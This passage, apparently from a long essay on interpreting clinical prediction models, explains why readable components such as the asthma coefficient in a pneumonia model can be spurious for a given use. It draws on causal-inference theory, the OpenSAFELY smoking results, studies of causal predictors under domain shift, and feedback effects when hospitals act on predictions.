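Westreich and Greenland recommend stating which kind of effect each coefficient represents and fitting a separate model for each variable whose total effect matters. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* goes further and advises against interpreting confounders' coefficients at all, since the model holds constant an exposure that those confounders affect. This advice is safe but too broad, because the smoking coefficient is a meaningful direct effect if there is no hidden U. Interpreting it that way, however, requires establishing that there is no U, which the regression output cannot do.

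This difficulty arises in any model that adjusts its inputs for one another. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) point out in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* that a single regression applies the same set of adjustments to every coefficient, although an adjustment that one input needs may distort the estimate for another. Adjusting for smoking makes sense when estimating the effect of age on mortality with smoking as a separate influence, but it hides part of the effect of alcohol if drinking leads people to smoke. The curves of a GAM are mutually adjusted in the same way, so plotting 46 of them raises the same problem as listing 46 regression coefficients in a paper's Table 2.

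Refitting the model without a suspected input gives an ambiguous result. In the three-variable example, dropping Z raises the coefficient of X from 0.3 to 0.6. This introduces confounding if Z causes X, but restores a missing part of X's effect if X causes Z. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo add that odds ratios can change after adjustment even without confounding, because of how odds behave when averaged over groups. Analysts also cannot leave the choice of adjustments to software. *What question are we trying to answer?* explains that an algorithm cannot tell from the data it receives which variables are confounders, colliders or intervening variables.

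### Smoking and death from COVID-19

*OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the records of 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 died with COVID-19 between 1 February and 6 May 2020. It used Cox models, which a reader can inspect much like a logistic regression. Each coefficient converts into a hazard ratio, the factor by which an input multiplies the rate of death. The hazard ratio for current smokers compared with people who had never smoked depended on which other inputs the model included.

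| Other inputs in the model | Hazard ratio for current smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 | 1.05–1.23 |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90–1.06 |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98–1.18 |
| All the main risk factors except ethnicity | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |

The full model had the most inputs, and its confidence interval excluded 1. A reader who saw only that model could conclude that smoking reduces the risk of dying from COVID-19 by 11%. Some researchers at the time were proposing that nicotine might protect people.

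Williamson and colleagues added inputs one at a time to the model with age and sex, and found that chronic respiratory disease accounted for most of the change. Smoking can cause such disease, which may make COVID-19 more deadly, so holding the disease constant leaves part of smoking's harm out of the estimate. For this reason the researchers warned against interpreting the 0.89 causally and fitted the model with demographic inputs only. They concluded that any increase in risk from smoking was probably small and that the data did not support a protective effect.

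Their explanation is convincing, but it relies on knowledge of lungs, not on the four hazard ratios. Other causal arrows are possible. People with failing lungs have good reason to quit smoking, so respiratory disease may also affect who counts as a current smoker, which would make it a confounder as well as a mediator. It might be a collider if, for example, air pollution contributes to both lung disease and COVID-19 deaths. Each possibility would change what the adjustment does, and a reviewer could not tell from the coefficients which one is right.

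The hazard ratio for high blood pressure changed in almost the same way. It was 1.09 with adjustment for age and sex, 0.97 after the researchers added diabetes and obesity, and 0.89 in the full model. Here, however, part of the adjustment is probably right, because obesity can raise blood pressure, so it is a plausible confounder. Both ratios therefore fell from above 1 to 0.89, but the appropriate response to each is different. High blood pressure was also associated with about three times the risk among people under 40 (3.10) but a lower risk among those over 80 (0.73), and Williamson and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

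The outcome also combined two steps, catching the virus and dying from it. In a later Swedish cohort, described in *Does misclassification of former tobacco smokers explain the ‘smoker’s paradox’*, current smokers were less likely to be diagnosed with COVID-19 than non-smokers (relative risk 0.79). Their relative risk of death with COVID-19 as the main cause was 1.28, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 2.62, so the estimate is compatible with anything from considerable protection to considerable harm.

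### The causal hierarchy theorem

The examples so far are special cases of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) states it in terms of structural causal models. Such a model has a probability distribution for background factors and one equation for each observed variable, which computes that variable from the background factors and some of the other observed variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant.

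A structural causal model can be used to answer questions on three layers. The first layer concerns seeing, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second concerns doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third concerns alternatives to what actually happened, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin. A predictor trained on past records belongs to the first layer.

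Bareinboim and colleagues say that, for a given true model, the second layer collapses to the first if every model that agrees with the true one about all observations also agrees with it about all interventions. Correlations would then be enough to answer every question about what an action would do. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that the layers almost never collapse, in the mathematical sense that the exceptions have measure zero, much as a dart has no chance of landing on one exact point. The researchers connect the theorem with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's older motto, "no causes in, no causes out".

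Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that, without assumptions, the distribution of observations never determines all the effects of interventions. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) makes the same point by stating that for any causal model, one can find another that implies the same distribution of observations but different effects of interventions.

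When an input X and an outcome Y are associated, it is easy to construct two different causal models that produce their joint distribution. In the first, X takes each value as often as it does in the data, and Y then follows with the frequencies recorded for that value of X. Setting X from outside changes Y exactly as the fitted predictor implies. In the second, a hidden factor determines both X and Y for each patient, and each pair of values occurs as often as it does in the data. Setting X from outside replaces the value the hidden factor gave it but has no effect on Y. Both models fit any dataset of recorded X and Y values equally well, regardless of its size or the shape of the fitted curves.

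The hidden factor is often contrived, and a doctor would be right to dismiss it in many cases. Nobody needs a statistical argument to reject the idea that a patient's age and risk of death are connected only by a common cause. But the doctor rejects it by using knowledge about people and disease, which is Cartwright's point. The theorem shows only that such knowledge is necessary, and doesn't address how good it is.

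Bareinboim and colleagues also show that the disagreement can be large. In one of their examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug works only for the quarter of patients who have a certain trait, and doctors prescribe it in response to a symptom that occurs only in those patients. A model trained on these records would give the drug a large favourable coefficient, and giving the drug to everyone on that basis would increase the number of deaths.

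The theorem still applies when a more powerful model replaces the readable one. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) considers neural networks that have the form of structural causal models. For almost any true model, there is such a network that reproduces the observations perfectly but predicts the effects of interventions incorrectly. Requiring the network to respect a known causal graph can correct those predictions, but the graph has to come from another source. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version of the problem without probabilities, in which models fit the same individual history but predict different effects of interventions.

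*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information the observations leave out. In a family of models constructed for the purpose, a fixed-length description can capture the observations completely, but the number of bits needed to describe the interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. The growth is quadratic because whether a causal arrow connects two variables is a separate question for each pair. Real data may leave fewer questions open than this worst case, but a handful of causal facts is unlikely to settle whether each component of a large model is spurious.

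Experiments can show the effects of an intervention, but they can't answer every question about what would have happened otherwise. Ibeling and Icard give a very small example in which a cause and an effect each occur with probability one half, and intervening on the cause doesn't change the probability of the effect. If the cause is a treatment and the effect is survival, half of the patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half, and no trial could distinguish these possibilities. A reviewer faces the same kind of question when asking whether a particular asthmatic survived *because of* intensive care.

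### When independence narrows the options

Observational data can still rule out some causal structures, because causal graphs differ in the conditional independences they imply. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose X and Y are linked only through Z. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are associated overall but independent given Z. If Z is instead a collider, X → Z ← Y, then X and Y are independent overall but associated given Z. Data with this second pattern point to the collider. Data with the first pattern fit all three of the other graphs, so they cannot show whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other.

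Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. According to *The Causal Description Gap*, the standard methods for discovering causal graphs from observations can narrow the graph down only to a set of Markov equivalent graphs. Every graph in the set fits equally well.

The sprinkler example is a good test because we know the true causal structure. Suppose a program receives unlimited daily records of the season, the sprinkler, the rain and the pavement. Within each season it would find the collider pattern and correctly infer that the sprinkler and the rain both affect the pavement. But it could not determine the direction of the arrows connecting the season to the sprinkler and the rain. The season might affect both, the sprinkler might affect the season and the season the rain, or the rain might affect the season and the season the sprinkler. We rule out the last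 two possibilities because we know that neither sprinklers nor rain can change the season.

In the earlier example with X, Z and Y, independence relations cannot distinguish the six possible causal orders. Each pair of variables is associated, even with the third held constant, and all six orders are Markov equivalent. The inputs people choose for a prediction model tend to be associated with the outcome and often with one another, so a reviewer may frequently face this situation.

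Even the correct inference about the pavement depends on two assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. Ibeling and Icard note that without this assumption, observational data alone can never determine a causal model. The second, called faithfulness, is that any independence in the data comes from the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel.

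Hospitals direct care towards the patients in the greatest danger, which pushes death rates closer together and can hide the effect of a disease. In the invented hospital described earlier, asthma has a coefficient of zero when about 64% of asthmatics go to intensive care. A program that relied on faithfulness would infer from the independence of asthma and death that asthma has no effect, although asthma is dangerous in that hospital. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Ibeling and Icard cite the mathematical version, in which violations have measure zero for any fixed graph if the strengths of the arrows are drawn from a smooth distribution. Hospitals do not choose treatments that way. The cancellation also need not be exact, because with a finite number of patients a small remaining association would look like chance.

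### Reading direction from noise

With other assumptions, one can sometimes tell cause from effect when there are only two variables and no independences to use. Ibeling and Icard report the known result that observational data determine the whole causal model if every relationship is linear, the noise is not normally distributed, and no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones.

A simplified example shows where the information comes from. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise is +0.87 or −0.87, also with equal probability and independently of X. Both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, as in the example with three structures. The four equally common cases are these:

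| X | Y | Remainder after predicting Y from X (Y − 0.5X) | Remainder after predicting X from Y (X − 0.5Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.37 | +0.87 | +0.32 |
| +1 | −0.37 | −0.87 | +1.18 |
| −1 | +0.37 | +0.87 | −1.18 |
| −1 | −1.37 | −0.87 | −0.32 |

Both regressions have a slope of 0.5. The regression that predicts Y from X leaves a remainder of +0.87 or −0.87 equally often, whatever X is, so the remainder behaves like independent noise. The regression that predicts X from Y leaves a remainder whose size depends on Y. It is 0.32 when Y is far from zero and 1.18 when Y is close to zero. This dependence would not occur if Y caused X linearly, with independent noise. An analyst who accepts the assumptions can therefore conclude that X causes Y.

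The test cannot show which direction is causal when two variables are jointly normal, because the remainder from regressing either one on the other is independent of the predictor. This is why the three structures with a slope of 0.5 were indistinguishable.

An analyst can check some of the assumptions with a plot, which shows whether the remainders look normal and often whether the relationship is curved. But the analyst cannot check the assumption that there are no hidden causes. If a hidden U with two equally likely values drove both X and Y, with similar two-valued noise in each, neither regression would leave an independent remainder, and the analyst would notice that something was wrong. But a different hidden factor could take four equally likely values and fix X and Y as in the four rows of the table. The data would then pass the test perfectly, and the conclusion that X causes Y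 would be false.

The result also applies to continuous variables with linear relationships, whereas the pneumonia model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from inputs that are also often yes-or-no. To use noise there, a researcher would need another method with its own assumptions. Hidden common causes would still be the main worry, because patients' habits, their income and a doctor's first impression can affect both the outcome and several inputs, and hospitals rarely record all of them.

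## How the intended use decides whether a component is spurious

A reviewer could know the whole causal structure and still not know which components to trust. The invented hospital is an example, since everything about it is known. Its asthma coefficient is −0.54 because 95% of asthmatics get intensive care, which lowers their death rate from 20% to 6.7%, below the 11% of other patients.

### One coefficient in three uses

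Suppose the hospital wants to forecast next year's deaths to plan its staffing, without changing anyone's treatment. For every 1,000 asthmatics, the model predicts 67 deaths, and apart from chance variation, 67 will die. A reviewer who distrusted the negative coefficient and set it to zero would raise the forecast to 110. Changing the coefficient to +0.70, the value that describes asthmatics without intensive care, would raise the forecast to 200, three times the true number.

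If the hospital uses the same model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics will be among the first to go, because their predicted risk of 6.7% makes them look safer than other patients. They won't get intensive care there. Even if home is otherwise no worse than an ordinary ward, 200 of every 1,000 asthmatics sent home will die, and the hospital's usual care would have saved 133 of them. The model predicted only 67 deaths per 1,000 because its forecast was for patients who nearly all receive intensive care.

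A second hospital might borrow the model and use it only for forecasting. Its patients and treatments are the same, but it has fewer beds, so only half of its asthmatics get intensive care. Of every 1,000 asthmatics, 130 die, almost twice the number the model predicts. A model fitted to the second hospital's own records would have an asthma coefficient of +0.19.

The causal graph is the same for all three uses, but they differ in how much of the path through intensive care remains. To judge whether the component is spurious, a reviewer has to know the graph and what care patients will receive once people start using the predictions.

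Rich Caruana makes this distinction for the real pneumonia model. In his 2017 account, he writes that an insurance company deciding what to charge and how much money to set aside would forecast more accurately with the asthma component than without it, but that a model used to choose between hospital and home should not assign asthmatics a lower risk. The slides for a talk, Caruana (2022), *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unedited model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he claimed that every model trained on medical data has picked up about half a dozen patterns that are true in the data but "wrong given what you want to use the model for".

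Insurers could use the predictions in more than one way. A low risk of death does not mean a low cost, and in the invented hospital asthmatics are expensive patients because nearly all of them go to intensive care. An insurer that used the predictions to decide which intensive-care stays to pay for would be making a treatment decision, with the same danger as using them to send patients home.

Sometimes the records cannot support a treatment decision at all. In the interview, Caruana gives the example of a policy of giving a daily baby aspirin to every patient admitted with certain kinds of heart disease. If staff follow it without exception, the records contain nobody who went without aspirin, so no model can learn what would happen if the hospital stopped. A model could still forecast deaths under the policy very well. In the invented hospital, the 5% of asthmatics who miss intensive care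 are the only evidence for the 20% death rate.

### Five standards, one component

To find out what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious", Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts. They screened a random 200 of the 713 results, kept the 49 relevant ones, and added 16 papers that those often cited. They read these 65 papers closely and identified four standards besides the causal one. They then applied the same scheme to the other 513 results, of which 222 were relevant, for a total of 287 papers.

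The table shows how many papers use each standard. The counts overlap because a paper can use several. The last column shows the result of applying each standard to the asthma component of the invented hospital.

| A model should use only associations that... | Papers | Verdict on the asthma component |
|---|---|---|
| hold in new data | 126 (44%) | Sound for next year's patients, spurious at the hospital with fewer beds |
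| are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Sound, because asthma is a disease of the airways |
| do no harm | 80 (28%) | Sound for planning staff, spurious for sending patients home |
| a person would use | 53 (18%) | Spurious, because doctors regard asthma as a danger |
| are causal | 12 (4%) | Sound, because asthma leads to intensive care, which saves lives |

The example assumes that asthmatics and other patients are otherwise alike, so the coefficient of −0.54 is the total effect of asthma in this hospital. Asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying there because it gets the patient into intensive care. The component is therefore causal, but using it to send patients home would still kill people. The barometer on the espresso machine is the reverse case, a non-causal input that is safe to use for reading the pressure.

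If the pattern in the real Pittsburgh records arose because doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia, the association is at least partly non-causal. Yet it would be less dangerous for deciding whom to send home, because many of those patients were never very ill and would have survived at home too. A reviewer who rejected the component only if it was non-causal would wrongly reject it in this case and wrongly keep it in the more dangerous case, where the association is causal.

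Bell and Wang's example comes from Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The position of the token differs between hospitals, and so does the share of patients with pneumonia, so the token helps predict the disease. Bell and Wang ask whether the fault is that the token is irrelevant, that it would mislead at other hospitals, that a physician would not use it, or that it could harm patients. The answer affects what the developers should do. If the problem is that the token is irrelevant, they can crop it out of the images, but if they are worried about other hospitals, they need X-rays from a fourth hospital.

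An association can hold in new data and still do harm, as happens in software that detects abusive comments. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so the link between mentions of them and abuse is real and stable. But a model that relies on this link will also flag innocent comments that mention these groups. Bell and Wang cite a study in which such systems often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

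The counts describe how researchers justify their concern in print, which may differ from how they choose which associations to remove. They also depend on a small team's reading of sometimes vague definitions. But the gap between 44% and 4% is too large for a few disputed papers to explain. Bell and Wang's main complaint about the most popular standard is that researchers seldom specify *which* new data an association should hold in. No association holds in every conceivable dataset, so without a stated deployment setting, the standard would make every association spurious.

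### Proxies that hold and proxies that fail

A proxy stays useful as long as whatever connects it to the outcome stays the same. A hypothetical blood test that, like D-dimer, turns positive because of a clot might be positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 20% of patients without one. A positive result would then mean a 33% chance of a clot at a hospital where 10% of patients have clots, and a 53% chance at one where 20% do.

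A logistic regression fitted at either hospital would nevertheless give the test the same coefficient:

ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 3.58

The formula contains only the rates at which the test turns positive, and these depend on how clots affect the blood. Only the model's constant changes, from −4.28 to −3.47, so a reviewer could move the component to the second hospital unchanged and adjust the constant. But if many patients there had some other condition that turns the test positive, the 20% rate of positive tests among patients without clots would rise, and the coefficient would be too large.

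*Feature salience* (2026) describes a less durable proxy. In a set of cat and dog pictures, one photographer mostly photographed dogs, so anything in an image that identifies the photographer helps to predict a dog. Models trained on this kind of confounded data did badly when the confounder became more or less common, as when the new set has none of this photographer's pictures. They also did badly when the confounder's influence changed, as when the photographer starts to photograph as many cats as dogs.

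A reviewer can ask about both kinds of change before a model goes into use, but can't find the answers by inspecting the model. The coefficients for the photographer's pictures and the blood test could be equal. We expect the one for the blood test to stay valid longer because clots affect blood in much the same way everywhere, while photographers can easily change their subjects.

### Testing the rule "keep only causes"

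The argument for using only causal inputs is theoretical. If a model includes every direct cause of an outcome, the probability of the outcome given those causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any of the other variables. A model that uses only those causes should therefore keep working in a new environment, while one that relies on proxies may fail.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with real data about people, including their income, health, schooling and voting. For each task, they held back one environment from training and tested the models on it. For example, they trained the income models on data from outside New England and tested them on New England. They tested the models of death in intensive care on patients with Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

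Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. Their wider "arguably causal" set also included plausible causes and inputs that might be both cause and effect. Of the 25 inputs in the diabetes task, they classed four as causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking) and 17, including those four, as arguably causal. They classed another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, as effects of diabetes.

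They trained about 42,000 models and chose among them by accuracy in the familiar environments. In all 16 tasks, models with every input were the most accurate in both the familiar and the new environment, allowing for margins of error. The arguably causal inputs also did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16. Five tasks included inputs known to be effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment.

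The models that used every input also lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than models with causal inputs did in seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller drop only for death in intensive care, and that was because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

That task shows a weakness of the comparison. Only five of its 7,491 inputs counted as causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. These five are weak predictors of who will die in intensive care. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome, so the study partly measures how much information a model loses when it drops most of its inputs. But a cautious reviewer who kept only the inputs that are almost certainly causes would lose the same information. To allow for mistakes in sorting the inputs, Nastl and Hardt also tried removing and adding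 single inputs, and their conclusion held.

The one odd result came from predicting whether students answer questions correctly in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill that a question tests, such as rounding numbers, improved accuracy at new schools, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this.

### Why the causal inputs did not travel better

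Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, they compared how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between environments. The relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. It changed little or not at all for many of the non-causal inputs, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

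They illustrate the point with simulated data:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, a and b are fixed, and s is the strength of the non-causal association, which equals 1 in the training data. The model with all inputs did better when s was still 1 in the test data, but the model with only x did better when s became −1, which reverses the association.

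The equation also shows how much r's strength has to change before dropping r reduces the error. Suppose there is a single r with b = 1, x and r are unrelated, and r and the noise each have variance 1. The model with both inputs still uses r's old strength, so its average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². The model with x alone has an average squared error of 1 + s², which is lower only when s is below 1/2.

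| Strength of the association in the new setting (s) | Error using both inputs | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

In this example, an unstable input is worth keeping until it has lost half its strength. This fits the theory, which guarantees only that a model of the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Nastl and Hardt make the same point, and in their simulations the causal inputs became the best choice only after a strong shift.

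The equation treats x and r in the same way, though. r is non-causal only because it is labeled that way, and the results would be the same if r were a cause whose effect varied from place to place. The simulation shows the harm of relying on an unstable input, whether or not that input is a cause.

Machlanski and colleagues think that the changes in the "causal" inputs point to mistakes in the sorting or to hidden confounders. The inputs may also change because a cause can have different effects in different places. In the invented hospital example, asthma is an unconfounded cause, yet its coefficient goes from −0.54 to +0.19 between two hospitals because one has fewer beds. The theory guarantees stability only for models that include every direct cause, and this one leaves out intensive care. Nastl and Hardt observe that social scientists don't generally expect causal effects to be the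 same everywhere. They give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Hidden confounders could also explain why non-causal inputs improve predictions. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate an outcome that rises with an input X within every environment, while a hidden confounder shifts between environments. A regression on the pooled data gives X a negative slope. Adding an input that carries information about the confounder improves predictions in new environments, even if that input has no effect on the outcome. Something similar may happen when a model predicts who receives food stamps, because each American state has its own eligibility rules. An input that carries information about a state's rules could improve predictions without being a reason why any household qualifies. Nobody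 can check this explanation directly in a real dataset, because the hidden confounder is not recorded.

Causal knowledge plays a larger role in other experiments. *CAFE* (2026) introduces a method that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new inputs from old ones. On American census data, its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three tests, a rival method that builds inputs from correlations did worse than the original inputs alone, so adding correlated inputs can hurt performance. But *CAFE* uses the graph as a soft preference rather than deleting everything that is not a cause.

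*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) comes closer to testing deletion. Its models were trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones. The version restricted to direct causes predicted well, but a version with all the variables predicted better.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong against routinely removing non-causal inputs from a forecasting model, but it does not show that the same model is safe for choosing treatments. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, a model predicts what happens to a new group of people, and nobody changes their care because of the prediction. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where causal methods may be useful. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues (2019), who trained models on intensive-care records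 from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its record-keeping software in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate, while models whose inputs grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into broader clinical concepts lost little accuracy.

### When predictions change the practice behind them

A model's predictions can also become wrong because people act on them. If asthmatics have a low risk because they receive aggressive care, a hospital that relaxed that care in response to the predictions would remove the reason for the low risk.

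Refitting the model on newer records may not solve the problem. Suppose the hypothetical hospital sends home any group of patients whose predicted risk is below 10% and refits its model every year on the previous year's patients, including those it sent home.

| Year | Predicted risk for asthmatics | What the hospital does | Asthmatics who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | Sends them home | 20% |
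| 2 | 20% | Admits them, 95% to intensive care | 6.7% |
| 3 | 6.7% | Sends them home | 20% |

Each model correctly describes the previous year but mispredicts the year in which it is used. The asthma coefficient alternates between −0.54 and +0.70. Someone comparing predictions with outcomes in the second year would conclude that the model exaggerated the danger threefold, even though its high predictions led to the care that saved the patients.

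The results would be harder to notice if the hospital kept records only of inpatients, as in the Pittsburgh project's main database. The deaths at home in the first year would not be recorded. The next model would have no data about asthmatics, since the hospital admitted none that year.

A gentler policy can hide the harm even when the records are complete. Suppose the hospital admits all asthmatics but decides how many get intensive care from their predicted risk p. It gives intensive care to a share 5p of them, so a predicted risk of 20% would get a bed for everyone. With death rates of 6% in intensive care and 20% outside it, the overall rate is then

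0.06 × 5p + 0.20 × (1 − 5p) = 0.20 − 0.7p

The first model predicts 6.7%, so about a third of asthmatics get intensive care and 15.3% die. The next model predicts 15.3%, so about three quarters get intensive care and 9.3% die. The swings become smaller each year until the prediction p equals the death rate. Solving p = 0.20 − 0.7p gives 11.8%.

From then on the model is accurate and passes every test on new patients. Its asthma coefficient is about +0.08, too small to attract a reviewer's attention. But 118 of every 1,000 asthmatics now die, compared with 67 before the hospital adopted the model. The reviewer would need the hospital's older records to discover this increase.

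## What a reviewer must know, and what can be done with a suspect component

Most of what a reviewer needs to judge a component is outside the model, as the hospital's older records are. The missing facts are of four kinds: what causes what, how staff recorded the values, how patients came to be in the data and what treatment they got, and how people will use the predictions.

### Four kinds of outside knowledge

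Without causal knowledge, a reviewer can't tell what a small coefficient means. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* works through a hypothetical study of whether low birth weight raises inflammation at age 21. Suppose a model of inflammation uses both birth weight and adult body-mass index (BMI). Its birth-weight coefficient may be near zero because birth weight has no effect, or because the effect passes through BMI, which the model holds constant. Childhood hardship, which affects both BMI and inflammation, could distort the coefficient further because it makes BMI a collider. To choose among these readings, a reviewer must know that BMI comes after birth weight and what else affects it.

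How a value is recorded can change what it means. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is, and a very low score normally indicates deep unconsciousness. In MIMIC-II, an early version of the intensive-care records described above, patients with a breathing tube have the lowest possible score because nobody could test their responses. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) found that 19% of patients with a tube died, compared with 28% of patients who had no tube and scored below 8. A component for very low scores mixes these two groups, and a reviewer cannot tell this from its coefficient.

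The same database has no value for the blood-oxygen ratio, a measure of how well the lungs work, in 54% of patients. Analysts often fill such gaps with the average, here 332.6. Nearly all the patients with missing values were breathing without a tube, while 60% of those with a measured value had one. Suppose that patients whose ratio really is about 333 die in 12% of cases and patients with a filled-in value in 5%. If nine out of ten patients at that point on the curve have a filled-in value, the death rate there is

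0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 12% = 5.7%

and the curve dips at a number with no medical significance. Chen and Tan (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, propose using Explainable Boosting Machines to detect damage of this kind and to investigate why values are missing.

Selection of who appears in the data can give a model a component for a relationship that doesn't exist in the population. In another example from *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, depression and cognitive decline both make people more likely to miss a follow-up visit. Suppose the two are unrelated and a fifth of people decline. Of those with neither problem, 90% return, compared with 60% of those with one and 10% of those with both. Among the people who return, 4% of the depressed and 14% of the others have declined. A logistic regression on their records gives depression a coefficient of −1.39, as if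 depression protected against cognitive decline.

Treatment can also affect a model's curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) examined a GAM trained on the records of a hospital with 26,564 child patients. The model predicts who will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so its curves reflect doctors' decisions as well as the disease. Predicted risk dips slightly at body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team, which included physicians, suspected that doctors wait at these temperatures to see whether a fever drug works, and that treatment then starts too late for the model to count it.

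The team based its decision about another curve in that model on the model's intended use. Predicted risk jumps when a child's blood pressure is more than 95 points above normal for the child's age, and readings that high are most likely errors. The team left the jump alone because a false alarm about sepsis does less harm than a missed case. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a similar jump in a screening model might call for the opposite decision.

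### Examining one component

A reviewer can begin with a causal graph. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* recommends starting with one input and the outcome, then adding whatever affects both. The arrows should come from knowledge of the subject, because several graphs can fit the same correlations. A node for unknown common causes shows that the graph is provisional. Each input needs its own graph, since the same variable can be a confounder for one input and a mediator for another. When inspecting a model, it also helps to add nodes for whether a person is included in the data and for what staff write down.

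The reviewer then marks the input's role, such as a cause of the outcome, an effect of it or a proxy, and lists the rival explanations for its component. For each explanation, the reviewer names a fact that would favour it over the others. The table does this for the Pittsburgh asthma component. Its third explanation is hypothetical and comes from asking how a diagnosis gets into a chart.

| Explanation | Fact that would favour it | Risk in using the component to send patients home |
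|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics get faster and more aggressive care | Among patients equally ill on arrival, more asthmatics go to intensive care | High |
| Doctors admit asthmatics with milder pneumonia | Emergency departments admit asthmatics at a severity at which they send others home | Lower |
| Staff often fail to record asthma in patients who die soon after arrival | Family doctors' records show asthma in many of these patients | Unknown until someone corrects the charts |

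More than one explanation may be true, and none of the 46 inputs contains the facts in the middle column. The procedure therefore ends with a request for specific records, which is more useful than a note that the component looks odd. If nobody can obtain the records, the reviewer has to compare the harm that each possible mistake would do. Wrongly keeping the component could lead to asthmatics being sent home and dying, while wrongly removing it would mostly waste some hospital beds.

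### The asymmetry of surprise

Few reviewers have time to draw 46 graphs, and reviewers are most likely to question the components that contradict their expectations. But whether a component surprises them does not determine whether it is spurious for the use.

| | Looks plausible | Looks surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Sound for the use | The reviewer keeps it | The reviewer may remove a good predictor |
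| Spurious for the use | The reviewer misses it | The reviewer may catch it |

The asthma component belongs in the bottom right cell, and the oxygen ratio in MIMIC-II belongs in the bottom left. Gennatas and colleagues found that the ratio was the most important input both for a random forest predicting death and for clinicians judging patients' risk. The clinicians were thinking of physiology, while the model used the ratio as a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube. A doctor who saw the ratio at the top of the model's list of inputs would probably approve.

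A component can also have the expected sign but the wrong size. At the invented hospital with fewer beds, the asthma coefficient is +0.19, which would not seem odd to a reviewer who knows that asthma is dangerous. But the model predicts that 13% of asthmatics will die, whereas 20% would die if the hospital sent them home.

The asymmetry limits how much a review can improve a model. Suppose 10 of a model's 50 components are spurious for its use and the other 40 are sound. Suppose also that 4 of the spurious components and 6 of the sound ones look odd. A reviewer who removes everything odd deletes more sound components than spurious ones. Of the 40 components left, 6 are spurious, so the reviewer approves a model whose share of spurious components has fallen only from 20% to 15%.

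### When experts are wrong or disagree

Gennatas and colleagues directly compared expert belief with data. They used data from 24,508 intensive-care patients to derive 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule picks out a group of patients by a few measurements. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk on a five-point scale without seeing how many had died. The researchers ranked the groups by the clinicians' ratings and by actual death rates, then looked for the largest differences between the two rankings.

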